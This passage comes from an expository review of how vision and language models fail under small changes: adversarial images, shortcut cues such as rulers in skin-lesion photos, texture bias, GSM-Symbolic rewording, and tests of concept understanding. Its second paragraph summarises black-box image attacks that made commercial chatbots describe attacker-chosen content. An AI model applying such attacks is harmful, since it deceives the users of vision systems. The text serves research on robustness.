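More than a decade of work on defences has reduced the problem without solving it. The most reliable defence, adversarial training, adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training set. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, then a record, when the best networks were close to 100% on clean ones. They predicted from the trend in their results that larger networks and more data would slowly raise accuracy to a ceiling of about 90%. They then showed people the images that their best network had misclassified, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks had changed the image so much that it no longer clearly showed the original object. These unclear images are a fault in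 the test and account for part of the remaining gap.

Chatbots that accept images are also vulnerable, even when the attacker has no access to their internals. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, altered photographs until several freely available vision models represented them as pictures of something else. They then sent the altered photographs to commercial models and asked for a description. GPT-4o described the attacker's chosen content about 95% of the time and Claude 3.5 about 29%. In a 2026 follow-up, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, an improved attack succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-5, 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% on Claude 4.0. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the attacks can change each pixel by up to about 6% of its range, far more than in the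 panda picture. But GPT-5 was much better at general reasoning than GPT-4o and no harder to fool, so better reasoning did not make it more robust to this kind of attack.

### Shortcuts

The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are invisible to people, but networks can be misled in the same way by visible ones. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) called the general problem shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a rule that works on familiar data but fails when conditions change.

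The standard medical example is a skin-lesion classifier that treated rulers as a sign of cancer, a fault that Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) reported in their own network in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*. Dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so a ruler in the photograph indicated that a doctor was already suspicious. An ordinary test would miss the problem because new photographs from similar clinics contain rulers for the same reason. The shortcut fails when a patient photographs a mole at home without a ruler, and the classifier could then underestimate the risk of cancer.

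Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), writing in *JAMA Dermatology*, looked for a shortcut as Pfungst had with Clever Hans, by changing only the suspected cue, which was the ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They tested a commercially available network on 107 harmless moles, with and without ink. It correctly classified 84% of the moles as harmless without ink but only 46% with it. When they cropped the pictures to remove the ink, the figure rose to 97%. A doctor would not think that a purple line makes a mole more dangerous, so this is brittleness in the strict sense, and it occurred without an attacker manipulating the images.

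### Texture against shape

Rulers and ink affect one kind of photograph, but networks may recognise nearly everything by its surface. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters and combine the results layer by layer. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Earlier work had found that a network could do well on ImageNet even when it was limited to small patches of each image and could not put an object's parts together, since a detail such as fur is often enough to identify a cat.

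Geirhos and colleagues tested the idea by setting the two cues against each other. They made 1,280 images in 16 categories, using a technique that repaints one picture with the texture of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes some of them, including a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin and a bear made of aluminium cans. The score, called shape bias, is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Answers that match neither do not count. People scored 96% and the networks between 17% and 43%. Later systems have come much closer to people:

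| Viewer | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 43% |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 31% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 22% |
| VGG-16 (2014) | 17% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs (2018) | 81% |
| ViT-22B, a very large Google network (2023) | 87% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier (2023) | 99% |

The second ResNet-50 is the most informative entry. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained the same network design on the result. The retrained network had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the original. The original network evidently relied on texture because texture predicted the labels of its training photographs, not because its design required it to.

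Vision-language models, which take images and text together, are even more flexible. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) could move one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the instructions. Measured shape bias therefore depends partly on how a system interprets the question. In a picture of a cat with elephant skin, "cat" is not inherently the correct answer, and someone sorting fabric samples would reasonably say "elephant".

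Forcing a choice between shape and texture also doesn't measure how well a viewer recognises each cue. A viewer who recognises both perfectly but slightly prefers texture gets the same score as one who cannot recognise shapes at all. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) therefore removed shape, texture or colour from images one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. By this method, the older networks relied mostly on shape, specifically local shape such as the curve of an ear rather than the outline of the whole animal. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite images relied more on texture.

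*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) supports a similar distinction between preference and ability, using 120,000 images of computer-modelled objects with the wrong textures. When the outline was the only cue to shape, five leading networks slightly favoured shape, identifying it in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People identified the shape in 87% of trials when asked for shape, and the texture in 56% when asked for texture. The networks received no such instruction, but they still named either cue in only about 61% of trials, well below people's score for shape alone. Their main weakness in this test was poor recognition of the objects, whichever cue they preferred.

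### Seeing the whole shape

If older networks detect ears and paws but not the arrangement of the animal, scrambling the arrangement should not affect their classifications. Baker and Elder tested this with pictures they called Frankensteins, in which all the parts of an animal's silhouette are present but in the wrong places. According to York University's *Study* (2022), the pictures confused people but did not affect the networks. A reverse test, described in *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, supports the same conclusion. Baker and colleagues added tiny serrations to the edges of silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. The networks' accuracy fell below chance, while people had no trouble.

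The broadest recent comparison appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. According to the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He of New York University and their colleagues tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the overall silhouette could identify the object. The German magazine Spektrum's *Maschinelles Sehen* mentions altered images that AI mistook for crossword puzzles.

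Because the study tested more than 200 networks, its results are hard to blame on one bad design. But they do not establish that networks are unable to learn whole shapes. Some of the gap between people and networks may reflect practice, since people see silhouettes from early childhood in road signs, cartoons and shadows, while most networks learn from photographs in which black cut-outs are rare. The study also used an average of five images per category, so it is better evidence of a general tendency than of which objects cause trouble.

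Other experiments suggest that practice matters a great deal. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested how well 50 people and 1,038 networks could recognise objects such as bananas and shovels from fragments of their outlines. An earlier report by the same group, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), found that most networks did barely better than chance, but that those trained on around five billion images began to approach human performance. Children need far less visual experience. At Temple University, Vladislav Ayzenberg and colleagues (2025) showed 3- to 5-year-olds pictures for a tenth of a second, with visual noise to distract them. The children beat the best vision models, except for some that had more visual experience than any human could have. The human advantage here seems to lie largely in how much people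 learn from limited experience, which is a real difference but doesn't set a fixed limit on what networks can do.

Researchers still disagree about whether new designs are needed. Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that texture bias is built into purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass information in only one direction, and that more data will not remove it. The repainted ImageNet results count against this, though a defender could reply that a high shape bias may still come from local pieces of outline. Doshi (2025) challenges Kayyam's position more directly, finding that ordinary feed-forward networks do not join up broken contours as people do but can learn to with some extra training.

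Visual anagrams are pairs of images that arrange the same small pieces into two different objects, so a viewer must use the arrangement, not just the pieces, to identify both. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 models this way. A network restricted to small patches scored at chance, as expected. Transformers, which can compare distant parts of an image directly, scored best, especially those trained on unlabeled images or on images paired with text. Design and training both seem to matter, and the best models did not have to give up texture to use shape.

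Training networks on experience more like an animal's may also help. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, May 2026) reported the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. The networks had learned from sequences of views of a scene, together with information about the viewer's movement. Results for moving images are more mixed. In *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, Kar (2026) disrupted the appearance of objects in videos but preserved their motion. People still recognised the objects, and activity in the part of the macaque brain that represents objects stayed informative, but most video-recognition networks did poorly. Networks trained to predict what happens next did much better, but none reproduced the macaque brain's shift over time from representing how an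 object looks to representing how it moves.

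## Rewording experiments: the same question asked another way

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on text as on images. They take a question that a model answers correctly, change its names, numbers, wording or order, or add an irrelevant fact, and measure how far accuracy falls. Text has no equivalent of a tiny change to every pixel, because one short word such as "not" can reverse a question. Researchers therefore have to show that each change leaves the correct answer the same.

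In the problem "Maria buys 3 pens at $2 each. How much does she pay?", changing the name to Ahmed makes no difference to the task. Changing 3 to 347 keeps the method but makes the multiplication harder, and a 10% discount adds a step. Saying that two of the pens are blue is irrelevant, but saying that two are faulty might not be, because a reader could reasonably think that Maria returned them. A model that fails because of the name or the blue pens is brittle, but a failure on the other versions may only mean that the new question is harder or less clear.

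Rewording experiments also need to control for chance. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, and a researcher keeps only the questions it got right the first time. If the researcher asks those questions again in exactly the same words, the model's score will fall from 100% to about 90% by chance alone.

### GSM-Symbolic and the kiwi problem

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned each of 100 word problems from GSM-8K into a template with slots for names and numbers. They filled the slots in different ways to make 50 versions of each problem, 5,000 in all, and gave them to 25 models. They also wrote versions with extra steps, and a set called GSM-NoOp (for "no operation"), in which each problem includes a statement that seems relevant but does not affect the answer.

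In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever the size of those five. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the small ones and answered 185.

The scores below, in per cent, are for four of the models:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses that matter | One irrelevant statement |
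|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92 | 88 | 63 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

The o1-preview row is the most informative. Adding clauses that made the problem harder did not lower this early reasoning model's score, but adding an irrelevant statement lowered it by about 15 points, so neither length nor difficulty can explain the loss. Mirzadeh and colleagues then showed some models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement. This made little difference to several models but helped some weaker ones a good deal.

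Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data, in which a phrase like "five of them were smaller" often leads to a subtraction. They also proposed that language models of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning. Developers have since replaced all these models, and other researchers have challenged the numbers and the conclusion.

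### How much of the loss was brittleness?

The evidence from new names and numbers is weak. If a model has probability p of solving each problem, and its results on different problems are independent, the standard deviation of its score on 100 problems is √(100 × p × (1 − p)). For p = 0.8 that is 4 points, so the model's scores on two equally hard sets can easily differ by several points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a critique in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that the variation across the 50 versions was no larger than chance would produce.

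The new problems also contained larger numbers. In one template, the original problem had 62 toys and the new versions had between 100 and 500. ICLR Blogposts measured how often small models made mistakes in addition and estimated that, in this template, the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums right from 87% to 82%. Its actual score across all the templates fell from 88% to 82%.

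Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original models, all fairly small, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. In four of those, the effect disappeared after they accounted for the size of the numbers. Phi-2 lost accuracy when it did the sums itself but not when it wrote a short program to do them, which points to poor arithmetic. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on patterns from training.

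In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the drops were not significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that a reasoner who has understood a problem should solve every renamed version of it, so even chance variation is a bad sign. This is a fair point about changing names but much less convincing about changing numbers, since someone can understand a problem perfectly and still forget to carry a digit.

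The accuracy losses on GSM-NoOp are far too large to be chance, but they may come from ambiguous wording rather than poor understanding. People usually mention things for a reason, so someone who says that five kiwis were small may mean that they should not count. Apple did not release the problems, so outsiders cannot check how many of the added statements were ambiguous in this way.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 rerun of the 2024 experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, used new distracting statements. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable ones, and GPT-5.5 judged which were irrelevant to the problem. With all 945, scores fell about as much as they had in 2024. With the 117 that GPT-5.5 approved, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is small enough to be chance. Since GPT-4o was one of the models that did badly in 2024, much of the original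 loss could be due to ambiguity in the distracting statements.

 

However, the filter may have been too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected the statement "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which most people would ignore if the question was about today's price. A model that tends to use such statements is also likely to label them ambiguous, so the filter may have removed the statements that distract models. Ambiguity also does not explain every failure from 2024. In another GSM-NoOp problem, Liam buys supplies that come to $291 at current prices, and the task is to find what he should pay now. The problem includes the detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The o1-preview model subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

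Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, used a better control by rebuilding the GSM-NoOp problems and matching each distracting statement with a neutral one of the same length with the same numbers. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and describe the neutral statements as less distracting. This suggests that at least part of the drop in accuracy comes from a statement's apparent relevance, not just the extra words and numbers.

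Smaller reasoning models were still easy to distract in early 2026. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant details to word problems in Bangla. The accuracy of the reasoning model Qwen 3 8B fell by 14 to 20 points, while that of ordinary models fell by up to 41. The most harmful details were quantities that belonged to someone or something else in the story. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation here, since it is clear, for example, that a neighbour's apples don't belong to the shopkeeper.

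### Typos, spaces and quotation marks

A misspelling raises fewer questions of interpretation than an irrelevant fact. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a Meta project from March 2026 with results updated in October, altered the questions in eight existing benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, logic, mathematics and programming. They made four sorts of change:

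- **Words:** misspelling, splitting, merging or deleting words, or adding spaces between them.
- **Padding:** putting spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the question.
- **Additions:** adding a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrase:** having GPT-4o reword the question.

The next table gives the loss in percentage points from the most harmful change of each sort, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks:

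| Model | Words | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding is the clearest test of brittleness, because putting a few quotation marks around a question adds no information. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by nearly 22 points but the two commercial models' scores by less than 2, so this weakness was almost absent in the best models tested.

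Changes to words hurt every model, large or small. But these changes were severe, since the standard setting gave each word a 50% chance of being misspelled. A person might also do worse on a graduate-level science question with half its words misspelled. Three experts compared samples of the original and altered questions, and an AI judge checked a larger set and found that 99.8% kept the information needed to answer. The experts did not answer the questions themselves, though, so these checks don't measure how well people would do if they saw only the altered version.

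Small losses in accuracy can still change how models rank against each other. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Pairs of changes reduced accuracy more, lowering Qwen 3 8B's score on one benchmark by up to 45%.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results came from the wording. They scored each answer Y as 1 if it was correct and 0 if not, and split the variance into two parts:

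Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) comes from some questions being harder than others for the model. V(prompt) comes from questions the model answers correctly in some versions but not others. The brittleness score, which is V(prompt) divided by the total, was around one half for most of the open models and above one quarter for the commercial ones.

A score of one half can occur even when rewording affects only a small share of the questions. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly in every version, and the other ten correctly in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 95%, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. V(prompt) is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, which gives a brittleness score of 53%. The score also includes ordinary chance variation, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once.

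Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy more than robustness. Romanou and colleagues tested this only on Claude Opus 4.5, using the three most harmful changes to words. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled, but the average loss from altered wording fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4. The reasoning was worse when the questions were garbled, and better reasoning was associated with better answers. One plausible explanation is that extra steps help little if the model has already misread the question.

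Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution with a planted mistake, such as 9 × 4 = 15, and asked them to finish it. Small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy, but larger ones lost much less. The experiment tests whether models can recover from errors rather than brittleness in the strict sense, because a planted mistake is not a harmless change.

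*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, February 2026), a survey, lists many other changes that affect answers, including the order of the options, a number mentioned early in the prompt, and a switch from first to third person. Models that pass standard tests about what other people believe can fail after small changes to the story, and some give contradictory moral judgements when the wording changes slightly. The survey is good evidence of how varied these failures are, but not of how common they are, because its purpose is to collect failures and many of its examples involve models from 2023 and 2024.

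### Common questions and rare ones

Such changes can affect a system that solves the original problem, and the leading explanation is that models do best on what is common in their training text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model trained to guess the next word would do better on common tasks and probable answers, even when the correct answer doesn't depend on probability.

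One test used a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A person who can decode a shift of 13 can also decode a shift of 12, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

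GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. It decoded a cipher with 51% accuracy when the hidden text was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. Similarly, it could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

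Bayes' rule, which describes how to combine evidence with prior expectations, suggests how this could happen:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

In a cipher, the first factor on the right should determine the answer, because only one sentence fits the letters. But if a model decodes the letters unreliably, several sentences may seem to fit, and the second factor will favour the most ordinary one. The apocalypse sentence fits this explanation, since it is fluent English but the wrong message. The kiwi error has a similar explanation if word problems in the training text rarely include a number that the solution does not need. Using every number would then be a shortcut, like treating a ruler as a sign of cancer.

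McCoy and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on tasks they chose because the models were likely to make mistakes. In 2024, the same researchers found that OpenAI's o1, which was trained for reasoning, did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but was still more accurate when the task or answer was probable.

Contamination, where the training data include the test questions, can make a model look brittle when it is not. If a model has memorised answers to some of the original questions, its score will fall on new versions even if the rewording does no harm, because memorisation inflated the original score. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one reason why 21 of the 25 models they tested did unusually well on the original problems, but they did not check for it, and the larger numbers in the new problems could also explain the difference.

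A more direct test is to write new problems of the same difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM-8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, but the strongest models showed little sign of this. Contamination can also hide brittleness. Apple published the GSM-Symbolic templates in 2024, so a later model may score well because it trained on them.

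### What people do

Most of these experiments assume that people would pass. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a student with real mathematical understanding would not be confused by a change of names, but tested no students. McCoy and colleagues described their tasks as straightforward for people. The LessWrong rerun relied on AI models to decide which statements a reasonable reader would ignore. The assumption is safe enough for a few quotation marks, but less safe for irrelevant facts and unfamiliar content.

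Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble asked 97 French schoolchildren, aged about seven to nine, how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. The question has no answer, but 76 of them worked out an age from the numbers. This looks very much like the kiwi error and probably has a similar cause, since school problems nearly always require using the numbers they contain. The comparison is loose, because nobody gave the children the GSM-NoOp problems and adults would presumably do better.

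Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested people and language models on the same kinds of logic problem in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. One task was to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, as in the argument "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly." The conclusion is believable, but it does not follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. Both people and models answered more accurately when the logically correct answer agreed with everyday knowledge of the world.

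They also used the Wason selection task, a classic puzzle with four cards that each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose A and 4, or A alone. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the under-age customer.

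The two versions have the same logical form, so people are brittle here by the definition used for machines. The larger models did much better than people on the Wason task and made different mistakes. Few would conclude from people's mistakes on the card puzzle that they do not understand the word "if", and a model's failure on one version of a problem is equally weak evidence that it understands nothing about the others.

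## Tests of whether a correct answer rests on the right concept

A system can give the right answer for a reason that has little to do with the question, as the horse Clever Hans did with arithmetic. Rewording the question sometimes exposes this, but only indirectly. Researchers have therefore also asked models to define a concept and then use it, to state the rule behind an answer, and to apply a familiar rule to unfamiliar symbols.

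### Potemkin understanding

Short exams work because students misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, rather than five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a question or two will reveal it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, so it could pass a human exam without understanding the subject.

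Their definition starts with the set of all texts that are relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to a text x if x is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a smallest set of texts S with this property:

If a person could hold f, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

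By definition, a person who answers all the keystone questions, S, correctly must have the right concept. A model has Potemkin understanding if it also answers every question in S correctly, but its interpretation of the concept, f, differs from the correct one, f\*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

Suppose people held only three views of what makes a poem a haiku: 5-7-5 syllables, 5-8-5 syllables, or any three lines. A single 5-8-5 poem would then be a keystone, because only people with the right rule would reject it. But a model that rejected every poem containing a comma would also pass if that poem had one.

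To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but chose words that did not rhyme when it had to write text in that scheme. When asked about the result, it recognised that the words did not rhyme.

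For concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples when deciding whether each one fit the concept. The published rate for this task is 0.55, double the share of errors, because it is scaled so that random guessing scores 1. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, did no better than the others overall.

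A further test measured each model's consistency. The model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o's judgments were inconsistent with its answers about 32% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only about 2%. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, but DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39% of the production tasks, so many of its errors look more like stable misconceptions.

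One reason to be cautious about these results is that a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people, since a student can memorise one. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this, and say we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen them use it. When they required several correct classifications as well as a definition, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions.

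The study also had no human control group, so its claim that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes depends on the researchers' reading of examples. The claim is easy to accept for rhymes but less obvious for psychological biases, where the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum on which people ask whether they are overreacting. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with an expert about whether a particular post shows it.

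A mistake doesn't always reveal a wrong concept, either. In another example, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers, but it later rejected its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues count the rejection as a misunderstanding, but it could also be the kind of slip people often make with cousins.

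The experiment is good evidence that a model's definition of a concept is a poor guide to how well it will use the concept. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept altogether, because GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and detect a failure to follow it, even though it could not write lines that followed it.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked solvers for each puzzle's rule as well as its answer. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, an easier relative of the ARC-AGI benchmark with 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

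The models received the puzzles either as images or as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. On text, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% right, compared with 73% for people, who had seen the puzzles as images in an earlier study. Beger and colleagues then sorted the stated rules into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and those that did not fit them. The results below, in per cent, are for models that could also write and run Python code:

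| Model | Correct on text | Share of those resting on an unintended or wrong rule | Correct on images | Intended rule stated on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 28 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

For people, about 7% of correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule.

In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is a single cell. One person wrote: "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." With text input, o3 gave essentially the same rule. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, "sort them in ascending order, then return the second smallest value". Claude's rule fitted all the demonstrations and gave the right answer, but it doesn't depend on which cell is in the middle. If the colours in a row are numbered 2, 5 and 8, both rules give 5. If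 the middle cell is 9 instead, the person's rule gives 9 but Claude's gives 8.

The numbers for the colours were arbitrary, but several models produced rules that treated them as meaningful. Other rules depended on whether a cell touched its neighbours, even though the puzzle was about whole objects. People's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules, and cells, rows and values less often.

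On images, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6% without Python. Even with Python, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They tended to misjudge the grid's size or put an object slightly out of place. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts on text and underestimated it on images.

The models relied on shortcuts more often than people did, but how much more often is uncertain. About 19% of the human rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were shortcuts, the human figure would rise to 26%, almost the same as o3's, but that is unlikely. Excluding them gives a human figure of 9%. The earlier study also collected no human rules for wrong answers.

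People might also use number patterns if they saw only numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that other researchers had taken high scores on this same text format as proof of humanlike abstraction, and that the scores do not prove it. This answers those researchers but leaves open how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format.

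A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer. The models' grids matched their stated rules more than 90% of the time, but a model could have written a matching rule afterwards as a summary. The rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. All three models date from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

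### The letter-string dispute

The middle-cell puzzle suggests another kind of test that keeps the concept but changes the symbols. Letter-string analogies work well for this. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 these problems and several other kinds of analogy. GPT-3 matched or surpassed people in most settings, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without specific training.

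Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, suspected that the model was relying on familiar material. They rearranged up to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols, and always showed the new order alongside the problem. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while three GPT models did much worse as the alphabets became stranger. Averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75% and GPT-4 45%. On the hardest problems, people scored 26% and GPT-4 about 20%.

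Lewis and Mitchell made similar changes to the other analogies. One kind is a three-by-three grid of digits with a missing entry, normally at the bottom right. When they moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols changed neither score much, so unfamiliar symbols do not always lower performance.

In a reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued that language models did poorly on problems in a scrambled alphabet because they were bad at counting, which they needed to do to work out each letter's position in the list. GPT-4 alone solved 22% of their scrambled problems. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, and it used the code only to convert letters into positions.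 When they told this version not to use code, its score fell to 22.5%.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the idea that the task requires counting. A person can see which letter follows *p* in a scrambled alphabet without knowing that *p* is the 21st letter. GPT-4 could do this too, naming the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. But when Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 two letters and asked how far apart they were, it was right only 11% of the time.

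These results are compatible, because finding the next letter on request is easier than noticing, without a hint, that one letter in an example has been replaced by the next. The dispute is about whether noticing this is part of making the analogy. Webb and colleagues treat it as a preliminary, like reading the question. Lewis and Mitchell hold that the test is supposed to measure the ability to see what "next" means in a new setting. Lewis and Mitchell have the better case on next-letter problems. But the coding result is evidence against the view that GPT-4 could only repeat analogies from its training, since GPT-4 chose a workable method for an alphabet it was unlikely to have seen.

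Children provide another comparison. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave five short problems in each of three alphabets to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. These are the percentages correct:

| Solver | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
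| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

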